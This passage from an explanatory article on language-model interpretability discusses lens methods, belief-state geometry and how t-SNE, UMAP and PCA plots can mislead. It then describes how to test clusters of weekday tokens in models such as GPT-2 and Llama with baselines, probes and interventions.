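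The correction can mislead, because M and c are trained to predict the model's final output from any information in the hidden state. If an early state contained only the fact that the last word was " to", the tuned lens would still learn to predict common verbs. A correct early prediction therefore shows that the hidden state contains enough information to predict the model's output, but the model may not have used that information yet.

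Researchers still use both methods. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives formulas for both in a study of whether a model's internal states reveal that its answer is correct. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logit lens as highly informative in the last third of a network but often gibberish in early layers. It presents the tuned lens as evidence that facts often emerge earlier than the logit lens suggests, but the reservation above applies to this conclusion.

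Hidden states may also contain information about words further ahead. *Future Lens* (2023) extended both lenses by training linear models to predict tokens several places later from a single hidden state. In experiments with artificial data, researchers can work out in advance what such information should look like.

### Shapes predicted in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text from sources whose workings they knew exactly. One simple source, which they use to explain the theory, repeats a cycle of three steps: it emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1). An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each step a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is a 1, the next digit is the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the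 second digit is also a 1, it must have been the random one, so the third is certain to be 0.

These probabilities are the observer's *belief state*. For a belief η, written as a row of probabilities, the update after token x is

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where T(x) is a table of the probabilities that the source emits x while moving from one step to another. With three steps, every belief is a point in a triangle. For a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal.

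Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal from the source alone. They then trained a transformer to predict Mess3's next token, without showing it the hidden states, and fitted a linear map from its 64-number vectors a to the beliefs b:

b ≈ Wa + c

Here W and c are a fitted matrix and vector. The last layer's vectors, projected in this way, closely reproduced the fractal.

The fit searches for the desired shape, so it could in principle have produced that shape from noise. Three checks make this unlikely. The researchers fitted the map to 20% of the inputs, and it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fit sent all the points to the centre of the triangle. They also repeated the analysis at several stages of training and saw the fractal emerge gradually.

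In Mess3, inputs with similar beliefs also have similar next-token probabilities, so the fractal could follow from accurate next-token prediction alone. A second source, RRXOR, emits two random digits and then a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities, so similar probabilities don't imply similar beliefs.

No single layer of the RRXOR model contained the predicted shape, but the combined vectors from all layers did. Distances between the projected points matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. A plot of the final hidden states would not have shown this structure, probably because the last layer can merge beliefs that lead to the same next-token prediction.

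This is much stronger evidence than a cluster that someone notices in a plot. People explain an unplanned cluster after seeing it, and with thousands of tokens to choose from, they can usually find an explanation that fits. Shai and colleagues used their theory to predict a position for every input before they examined the model, so the theory could have been wrong for many inputs. The experiments do not show how the model updates its beliefs, and the sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

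*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) applied PCA to models trained on Mess3 and found two fractals. The fractal in the final layer matched the belief geometry. The fractal between attention and the MLP had a markedly different structure, which the paper attributes to how attention combines evidence from earlier tokens. PCA uses no information about beliefs, so it could not have fitted either shape to the theory.

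Natural language is harder because nobody knows the hidden states of the process that generates it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. It used sparse autoencoders, which split each of the model's hidden-state vectors into a few active directions from a large set. Several directions that each respond to a different kind of context can span such a shape even if the model isn't tracking probabilities. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and a test that intervened on the model.

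Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known latent variable to ordinary-looking text. As Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its hidden states in one of eight unrelated directions, which were assigned positions on a ring. At each token, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone.

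A linear fit identified the active direction from the new model's hidden states 57.7% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, and an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process reached 76.2%. The fit explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. For a control model whose training text jumped between the eight directions at random, the figure was 41%, so most of the explained variation came from recognising the directions and only a little from information about the ring.

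Jerpelea also averaged the hidden states for each direction and plotted the eight averages with PCA. They formed a ring in the right order. But each switch was to a neighbouring direction, and the hidden states just after a switch could still contain traces of the previous one. This alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each document, the PCA ring disappeared.

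A plane fitted to the expected ring still explained 38% of the variance among these cleaner averages. Eight points can form a ring in 2,520 orders, and the true order fitted best. In both control models, the true order ranked near the middle. The ring is weak, though, because such a plane must explain an average of 2/7 of the variance, or about 29%, across all 2,520 orders.

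## When does a plot show false clusters or hide real ones?

A t-SNE plot can show two distinct clusters even when all the points are almost equally far apart in the full space. It can also show a shapeless blob when the data contain two clear groups. PCA often draws separate groups on top of each other, and it turns random sequences into smooth curves.

### The silhouette score

To say that a plot exaggerates clusters, one needs a measure of how separate they are. The usual choice is the silhouette score. For a given point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

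s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75. The score of a whole clustering is the average over all points. Values near 1 mean tight clusters that are far apart, 0 means no separation, and negative values mean points tend to lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

To calculate the silhouette score, each point must first be assigned to a cluster, either using labels such as "number" and "country" or with an algorithm such as k-means. The score in the full space often differs widely from the score in the layout. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a typical point might be at an average distance of 10 from the other points in its own cluster and 10.5 from those in the next nearest. Its score would be only about 0.05, even if nearly every point were closer to its own cluster by the same small margin.

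### Why t-SNE exaggerates separation

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace the exaggeration to a simple property of the method: t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. Its neighbour probabilities depend on exp(−d²/2σ²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the other points. Adding C to every squared distance gives

exp(−(d² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

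The factor exp(−C/2σ²) is the same for every neighbour of a point, so it cancels between the numerator and denominator. The software also chooses the same bandwidth σ as before, because perplexity depends only on the probabilities. t-SNE therefore produces exactly the same layout if it starts from the same positions.

Suppose all squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, and C is 100:

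| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 4 | 104 |
| Ratio of the two distances | 2 | 1.015 |
| Silhouette score in the full space | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| t-SNE layout | Two clusters | The same two clusters |

Bergam and colleagues prove that every clustered dataset has such impostors, with silhouette scores arbitrarily close to zero. Even a layout with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with almost no separation. They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

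The impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbours, so the groups in the t-SNE plot are real, but the plot misrepresents how far apart they are. Noise can also add a constant to every squared distance. If every vector has its own noise component of length √50, at right angles to all the others, each squared distance grows by 50 + 50 = 100. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring such noise may be useful. In a language model, a weak separation can still matter, because the next layer can amplify the one direction in which two groups differ.

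The exact result may need almost as many dimensions as points, but GPT-2 small has only 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens. If each point had its own random component of the same length in 768 dimensions, each squared distance would increase by about 100, give or take 3.6. That variation is larger than the difference of 3 between the clusters, so the layout would change. Adding a smaller constant might still not visibly change it.

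t-SNE is least trustworthy when all distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got very different layouts. They prove that any layout t-SNE can produce can also come from data this close to equidistant. They chose these changes deliberately, and accidental changes would rarely produce a neat picture. But nearly equal distances are common in practice, as in the Wikipedia paragraph vectors that de Bodt and colleagues tested.

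A layout that stays the same across repeated runs can still be misleading. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the layouts are extremely stable even though they fit noise.

### Cuts through continuous data

t-SNE can also divide a continuous range of points into pieces. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, studied what the t-SNE objective becomes as the number of points grows without limit. Their analysis helps to explain the cuts. The attraction between two neighbours at a distance r in the layout contributes a cost of log(1 + r²). Moving them from 1 apart to 10 apart adds 3.9 to this cost, and moving them from 10 to 100 adds only 4.6. In t-SNE's predecessor, which used a bell curve in the layout, the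 cost is r² and the same moves add 99 and 9,900. t-SNE can therefore tear a few neighbours apart cheaply, and the tear gives the other points more room.

In the simplest case, where both the data and the layout lie on a line, Calder and colleagues prove that there is one smooth best layout and infinitely many broken ones that score equally well, so the position of a break can be arbitrary. This fits the lab-grown brain tissue example, in which t-SNE and UMAP broke continuous development into clusters. A gap in the curve of BERT's year tokens could likewise be introduced by the layout, with no matching jump in the vectors.

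Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) describe the same weakness in t-SNE and UMAP as discontinuities, places where a tiny change in a point's full vector would move it a long way in the layout. Some of these jumps widen the gaps between clusters, and others create false small-scale structure.

### One point that hides two clusters

Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two non-overlapping clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

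The added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others, which makes it a hub like the glitch tokens near the mean of GPT-2 small's vocabulary. By a rough calculation, it receives about half of each point's total neighbour probability at a perplexity of 30. That leaves much less attraction to hold each cluster together.

The glitch tokens should do less damage than the point in the experiment, because many ordinary tokens have close neighbours of their own, such as " to" and "to". But a few dozen glitch tokens could still blur real groups in a plot of the vocabulary.

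The experiment closest to language model plots used 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics. Bergam and colleagues turned each article into a vector of 1,024 numbers with RoBERTa, a model based on BERT. They then added 220 points designed to link articles on different topics, which roughly halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE layout. Each added point was an average of ten random articles and the centre of a large cluster. The test shows how vulnerable the layout is to such points, but not how often the problem occurs, because a random sample of news would not contain them.

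### Outliers that disappear

Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the same articles did not harm the clusters, because t-SNE pulled the outliers in towards other points. Every point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, however far away its nearest neighbour is, so some other points always attract it. In the layout, a point's probabilities have no minimum total. An outlier placed far from everything would therefore have layout probabilities too small to match its neighbour probabilities, and the attraction would pull it back.

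Bergam and colleagues derive a numerical limit from this argument. They measure how isolated an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of the region those points occupy (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). In a t-SNE layout with many points, this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. A t-SNE plot of hidden states could therefore hide an extremely long vector that would dominate a PCA plot.

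The theorems apply only to t-SNE. For UMAP, the evidence consists of a few experiments:

| Change to the data | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Constant added to all squared distances | Proved to have no effect | Similar clusters in one dataset, in different positions |
| Tiny changes to equidistant points | Proved to allow any layout | Very different layouts |
| One point added at the centre | Proved to hide clusters at a perplexity of 1, and did so in tests at usual settings | Weaker effect, though several points can reshape the clusters |
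| Distant outliers added | Proved limit on how far they can appear | Absorbed, often deep inside clusters |

UMAP's formula makes the first row plausible. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from every other distance, so adding a constant to the unsquared distances leaves the neighbour weights unchanged.

The last row does not necessarily conflict with the extreme outliers in the UMAP plots of LLaMA by Ning and colleagues, because those points were isolated in the layout, whereas Bergam and colleagues studied points that were isolated in the full space. A point may be an outlier in one but not the other.

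### When t-SNE does recover clusters

Earlier theory was more encouraging. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that if the data are well clustered, each cluster contracts to a small ball during early exaggeration. The standard settings satisfy their conditions for up to roughly 20,000 points. The proof doesn't guarantee that the balls are separate, but from a random start two clusters are very unlikely to end up with the same centre. Arora, Hu and Kothari later proved that t-SNE keeps round, well-separated clusters apart.

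These proofs are consistent with the impostor datasets. The proofs assume clustered data and conclude that the layout has clusters. Someone looking at a plot has to infer clusters in the data from clusters in the layout, and the impostor datasets show that this inference fails.

The conditions are also stricter than they sound. Linderman and Steinerberger require every pair of points in a cluster to have at least a certain neighbour probability. Long or curved clusters rarely meet this condition because their ends are far apart. In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked standard test collections and found that 48% of the pairs within clusters broke the condition in one set of handwritten digits. Some pairs also broke it in the digit data that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as an example.

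Yang, Chen and Corander also present five large datasets in which neighbours mostly belong to the same cluster, but t-SNE shows either one mass or a scatter of tiny fragments. They tried perplexities from 10 to 150 on three of the datasets, but none revealed the clusters. Better optimisation didn't help either. Another method showed the clusters clearly, yet its layouts scored worse on t-SNE's objective, so that objective must favour the less informative picture.

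Li and Mossel prove an extreme version of this. If all the points are equidistant, their neighbour probabilities are all equal, and a two-dimensional plot can match them perfectly only by putting every point in the same place. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, a plot that achieves the best possible value of the objective puts almost all of them in a tiny ball.

This does not contradict the finding that nearly equidistant points can produce any layout, because the bandwidths differ. Li and Mossel's proof for the sphere keeps the bandwidths fixed, so small differences in distance stay small. A normal run with a perplexity of 30 shrinks them until each point has about 30 effective neighbours, which magnifies those differences. Normal runs also stop at a local optimum, where small moves no longer help, rather than at the best layout overall.

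In a simulation, Li and Mossel sampled 1,000 points from a sphere in 20 dimensions, leaving out a wide band around the middle so that two separate caps remained. t-SNE correctly drew the caps as two clusters. However, the arrangement inside each cluster was almost meaningless, and many points sat beside others that were not close to them on the sphere. A plot of token vectors could mislead in the same way, showing real clusters whose internal order is mostly noise.

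### Overlaps and arches in PCA

PCA avoids most of these problems because it is a linear projection, but it can hide much of the data's structure. Li and Mossel generated ten tight clusters whose centres were all equally far apart. t-SNE separated the clusters, but PCA did not. Ten equidistant centres need nine dimensions, and the data vary about equally in each, so the first two components contain only about 22% of the variance. Small random variations in the sample determine which differences between clusters appear on the plot.

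PCA also draws curves that people easily over-interpret. Suppose a path takes many steps of equal length, each in a new random direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Nothing about this path is periodic, and it never turns back. Yet PCA turns it into waves. If t runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end, the coordinate on component k is proportional to

(1/k) cos(kπt)

| Component | Shape along the path | Share of variance |
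|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half a wave | 61% |
| 2 | One full wave | 15% |
| 3 | One and a half waves | 7% |

With x = cos(πt), the second coordinate is ½cos(2πt) = x² − ½, so the plot of the first two components is a parabola. Both ends of the path are at a height of ½ and the middle is at −½, so the path seems to go down, turn round and come back up. Other sequences produce similar arches if their points become steadily less alike the further apart they are in the sequence. The order along the arch is real, but the turn alone is not evidence that anything changes midway through the sequence.

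This weakens some of the evidence for the helix in GPT-2's position embeddings. Three components capture about 90% of their variance, compared with 83% for a random path. A random path also gives each component a different wavelength, and three such waves plotted together form a twisted curve that can look like part of a corkscrew. A better sign of a true helix is a pair of components with the same wavelength, a quarter of a wave out of step, which a random path doesn't produce.

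Plots of a hidden state's path through the layers have the same problem, because a residual stream built from unrelated additions would also trace an arch. A bend in the middle layers is therefore no evidence that the model's computation changes there.

### How people misread the plots

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviews 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that contain dimensionality reduction plots. About 65% compared several clusters, 48% gave a meaning to regions or axes of the plot, and only 7% discussed outliers.

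Many of the papers that Cashman and colleagues surveyed used PCA to find clusters, although it is poorly suited to the task. Some labelled the axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2", as if these were measured quantities, or interpreted the distances between clusters in layouts that don't preserve them. One paper defined four clusters by the quadrants of the plot. Cashman and colleagues don't count how often each mistake occurred, and the papers come from outside computer science, so their survey doesn't show how common these errors are among people who study language models. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers in visual analytics, which is closer to computer science, for *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. They found that practitioners often used t-SNE and UMAP to examine relationships between clusters.

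Some researchers have run statistical tests on the reduced data. These tests are most likely to mislead when the same data also define the groups. If a researcher splits 1,000 normally distributed random numbers at their median and runs a t-test on the two halves, the t-value is about 42. That would normally be overwhelming evidence of a difference between two groups, but here the split created the difference.

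Cashman and colleagues also found that authors often used a plot to confirm a belief rather than to look for new ideas. In one paper, researchers measured honey with an electronic sensor and took the separate clusters on a PCA plot as confirmation that the sensor could distinguish honeys from different flowers. Training a classifier on all the measurements would have tested this directly.

A project to sequence the genomes of a million people in the United States drew criticism for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The plot seemed to show well-defined clusters, but according to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, they were an artefact of UMAP.

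### Should researchers use these plots at all?

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) use theory and measurements to argue that biologists should stop exploring their data with two-dimensional layouts. Projection typically preserved fewer than half of each cell's 30 nearest neighbours. They also found millions of small groups in which the cells were all equally far from one another, and UMAP scattered the cells in the same way whether those distances were small or large. In another test, two methods of merging datasets had mixed the cells about equally well, but the UMAP plots made it look as if one had succeeded and the other had failed.

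Ning and colleagues made their LLaMA plots by fitting UMAP to one sample of vectors and then placing others on the finished layout. Chari and Pachter did the same with random, evenly spread points on a layout fitted to data from real cells, and the random points took on a structure like that of the cells. A familiar shape in newly placed vectors may therefore come from the vectors used to fit the layout.

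Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange biological cells in a plot shaped like an elephant, then scored the plot by how well it preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. It did as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They argue that the standard plots are arbitrary too, since a deliberately absurd one is just as faithful to the data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion, because both scores measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and clusters. In t-SNE and UMAP layouts, a cell's neighbours predicted its type with more than 90% accuracy, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. Fewer than 40% of a cell's original neighbours were still its neighbours in these layouts,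 but the new neighbours were usually cells of the same type. Because the type labels came from clustering, Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

They also found that clusters had much higher silhouette scores in the layouts than in the full space. Bergam and colleagues would call this exaggeration. Lause and colleagues see it as a benefit, because distances in very high dimensions are so similar that preserving them would hide the cell types. Both interpretations are consistent with the mathematics. A t-SNE plot can make a weak but real grouping visible by increasing the separation between clusters, which also hides how weak the grouping is.

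The elephant argument fails because a picture that mixes up the cell types is clearly worse for finding them. Chari and Pachter's other evidence stands, and Lause and colleagues don't try to answer it. Both sides agree that the layouts distort distances and that nobody should use them for quantitative analysis. They disagree about whether a distorted picture is still a good source of hypotheses. Lause and colleagues think it is, if researchers then check each hypothesis against the full data. The surveys suggest that many authors skip this check, which makes the critics' advice more reasonable than it would be if biologists worked as the defenders describe. People who study language models have less excuse for skipping the check, because they have the full vectors and can usually run the model again on new text.

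## How can a cluster seen in a plot be tested?

A cluster in a plot only suggests a hypothesis about the model. To test it, a researcher states a precise claim, gathers text that was not used in the plot, measures the vectors in the full space, compares the results with baselines and varies the projection. Finally, the researcher changes the hidden states and checks whether the model's output changes. The days of the week are a good example because researchers have tried most of these steps on them.

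In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues sorted the directions found by a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters of similar directions, then rebuilt hidden states from layer 7 of GPT-2 small using one cluster at a time. With one cluster, the rebuilt vectors for weekday names formed a ring in calendar order when plotted on their second and third principal components. Months and twentieth-century years formed similar shapes in two other clusters.

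With 1,000 clusters and several pairs of components for each, an attractive shape would probably appear somewhere by chance. Engels and colleagues also ranked the clusters with an automatic score for two-dimensional structure, and the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. These high ranks support the visual impression. But eight clusters scored higher than the weekdays, and the researchers were unsure whether they had failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters.

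### State the claim

A ring of weekdays could support several claims, and each needs a different test:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Weekday names form a group | Other capitalised words lie just as close to them |
| The days follow calendar order | A different order gives a shorter route through them |
| Points between two days stand for times between them | "Late on Monday" moves no further towards Tuesday than "rainy Monday" does |
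| The model uses the ring to work out dates | Moving a hidden state around the ring leaves the answer unchanged |

A claim about a cluster should name the model, layer, tokens and distance measure. For example, a researcher might claim that after block 7 of GPT-2 small, hidden states at weekday names have a higher cosine similarity with those at other weekday names than with those at other capitalised words of similar frequency. Writing the claim down before looking at new data prevents the researcher from adjusting it to fit the results.

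The order of the days of the week is easy to test because seven items can form a ring in only 360 orders. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the hidden states for each day in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They then looked for the shortest closed route through the seven averages, using distances in the full space. The shortest route followed the calendar in every ring they fitted. For each ring, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 360.

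### Gather fresh text

A pattern can come from the choice of text sample and disappear in other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that produced the highest values in individual entries, or "neurons", of BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

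Two people then checked sets of ten top sentences for a shared pattern, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. The neurons were therefore no more meaningful than random directions. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections.

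Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the collections, which formed separate clusters in a UMAP plot of all 624,712 sentences. Sentences within any small region of BERT's space tend to be alike, so the extreme sentences from one collection usually share something. In the weekday example, the plot might likewise separate news from fiction if most of the weekday names came from news reports and most of the other words from novels.

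Gupta and colleagues tested the weekday ring on ordinary web pages. They collected 49,678 excerpts that ended in a weekday and were exactly 16 tokens long, so position could not differ between days. They used a random third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and analysed the rest. Excerpts of the same length that ended in other capitalised words served as controls. (With longer texts, a researcher should split the sample by document, so that near-copies of a passage don't end up in both parts.)

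The ring was much less tidy on web text. In Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, while the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. The days therefore overlapped considerably, which the ring of averages did not show.

To find out why, Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven distinct clusters appeared. Subtracting the average would have reduced the scatter even if the days had varied independently, but only to about 0.60 radii. The context must therefore move all seven days together, so the ring changes position from text to text but keeps its shape.

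### Measure in the full space

de Bodt and colleagues advise against running any further analysis on two-dimensional layouts, because the analysis will pick up their distortions. The simplest measurement in the full space is the agreement of neighbours' labels. For each hidden state, the researcher finds the ten nearest others and counts how many have the same label.

Suppose the sample contains the seven weekday names and 63 other capitalised words, each in 100 different texts. Weekdays then make up 10% of the 7,000 hidden states. If neighbours were completely random, the share with matching labels would be

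0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

A result of 85% sounds impressive, but it is only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

Reporting each class separately avoids this problem. An overall figure of 85% could mean that about 92% of the other words' neighbours have matching labels, but only 25% of the weekdays' neighbours do. The 25% is two and a half times the 10% expected by chance, so the weekdays may be weakly grouped, but most of their neighbours would still be other words.

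A second problem is that the nearest neighbours of one " Monday" are often other occurrences of " Monday", so agreement would be close to 100% even for seven words chosen at random. Ignoring neighbours that are the same word solves this. The chance level stays at about 82%, but a high score then means that different weekday names lie near one another.

The researcher can also compute the silhouette score in the full space, using the same labels. A score near zero alongside high neighbour agreement would suggest a real group separated from the others by a small margin. Both numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison.

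### Compare with a baseline

A baseline keeps some properties of the data and removes the one that the claim is about:

| Baseline | What stays the same | Meaning if it scores as high as the real data |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among the words | Vectors and group sizes | Any seven words would look like a group |
| Random vectors with the same mean and covariance | Anisotropy and dominant directions | The apparent clusters come from the overall shape of the cloud |
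| The same network before training | Architecture, tokeniser and text | Training did not create the group |
| Words matched for frequency, spelling and position | Those three properties | One of them may explain the group |

When shuffling labels, the researcher should give all 100 occurrences of a word the same new label. Occurrences of the same word naturally cluster together. Shuffling their labels one by one would split these clusters between labels, and almost any real grouping would then score higher than the shuffled baseline. If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the real labels, the p-value is 1/1,000.

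To create random vectors with matching covariance, a program draws a vector z of independent, normally distributed numbers and computes

x = x̄ + Lz, where LLᵀ = C

Here x̄ is the mean of the real vectors and C is their covariance matrix. The artificial cloud is stretched in the same directions as the real one but has no clusters. The artificial points have no labels, so the comparison needs a measure that works without them, such as the silhouette score of the clusters k-means finds in each dataset. If the real data score 0.12 and 20 artificial sets score between 0.10 and 0.13, the cluster structure is no stronger than the covariance alone would produce. For GPT-2 small, this test needs several thousand vectors, since 768 or fewer can't give a good estimate of the covariance.

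An untrained network gives every occurrence of " Monday" the same random token embedding. These occurrences may therefore cluster without any training, but " Monday" and " Tuesday" should be no closer together than any other two words.

Spelling is the hardest property to match for weekdays. All seven names end in "day" and start with a capital letter, usually after a space. Gupta and colleagues' control words share the capital and the position but not the ending. Words such as " Holiday" and " Faraday" would be a stricter control if the tokeniser keeps them whole. Spelling could plausibly explain a weekday cluster, but it can't easily explain why the days follow calendar order.

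### Control tasks for probes

Researchers often test a cluster by training a classifier, or *probe*, to predict a word's label from its hidden state. A powerful probe can succeed by memorising which words have which label. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

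They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 built on recurrent networks. The real task was to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large network learns random labels nearly as well. The large network's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because it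 makes individual words easier to identify.

Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table could solve one without learning any parameters, by returning the label each word had in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. This drop should not have occurred if the control measured only the probe's capacity to memorise. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

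Holding out whole words is a more direct check of the weekday claim. The researcher trains the probe on Monday to Thursday and half of the control words, then tests it on Friday to Sunday and the remaining control words. Memorising words can't help, because the test words weren't in the training data.

### Check the layout itself

Suppose the weekday group passes these tests but is missing from the UMAP plot. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, offer a way to locate the fault. Their two measures assess the weighted links between neighbours that t-SNE and UMAP start from, before the program draws anything:

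precision = weight of links to points with the same label / weight of all links

recall = share of all points with the same label that are linked to this one

If a " Monday" point has 15 equally weighted links and 12 of them lead to other weekday points, its precision is 0.8. Its recall is 12/699, or about 2%, because the sample contains 699 other weekday points. Raising the number of neighbours tends to increase recall and lower precision. If precision is low at every setting, the distance measure or the data are at fault, and no layout based on those links is likely to show the group. If precision and recall are both good and the group is still missing from the plot, the layout is at fault.

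Neighbour preservation, which de Bodt and colleagues used to compare projections, assesses the finished layout but can miss conspicuous errors. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat plane in three dimensions. PCA reproduced the plane perfectly, while t-SNE added patterns that were not in the data. Two standard measures, one based on distances and one on neighbours, each gave the two plots almost the same score.

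Their alternative, the *Gap Index*, measures the empty areas. It connects the points of the layout into a mesh of triangles and compares each triangle with the one formed by the same three points in the full space. If a triangle takes up a share A of the total area in the layout and a share B in the full space, its distortion is

(A − B) / max(A, B)

A triangle that takes up 4% of the layout but 1% of the full-space total scores 0.75, meaning that the projection has stretched it. A negative score means that the projection has compressed it. Colouring the triangles by this score would show whether the gap between the weekdays and the other words is wider in the plot than in the data. The index is new, and most of the evidence that it is useful comes from its inventors.

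Some points belong in more than one part of a plot, so no single position is correct for them. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) gives the example of "jaguar", which belongs with both big cats and car makers. A standard layout has to put it in one group or outside both. Measures of neighbour preservation may give such a point a low score, but the score doesn't show whether the cause is ambiguity or a poor layout. The paper proposes a method that finds points connecting otherwise separate neighbourhoods and draws a copy in each one. The token embeddings for " May" and " March" are likely to be such points, so their absence from a cluster of months would be weak evidence that the model treats them differently from other months.

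The researcher should also change the settings, the projection method and, as the repeated UMAP runs on LLaMA showed, the sample. For a ring, de Bodt and colleagues mention another check, *persistent homology*. It links points that lie within a certain distance of each other in the full space, gradually increases that distance, and records the range over which a hole persists before the links fill it. A hole that persists over a wide range is evidence of a real loop.

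### Intervene on the model

A cluster can pass all these tests even if the model never uses the distinction. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the second is 1 for weekdays and 0 for other words. A probe would separate the two groups perfectly. But if every later component multiplies the second entry by zero, changing it has no effect on the output. Separability shows that the information is present, but to find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the hidden state and check whether the output changes.

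Engels and colleagues did this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They covered every combination of seven days and one to seven steps, and every combination of twelve months and one to twelve steps:

| | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

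GPT-2 has the rings but does no better than chance on the calculations, so a ring in a plot does not mean that a model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues ran their interventions on the other two models.

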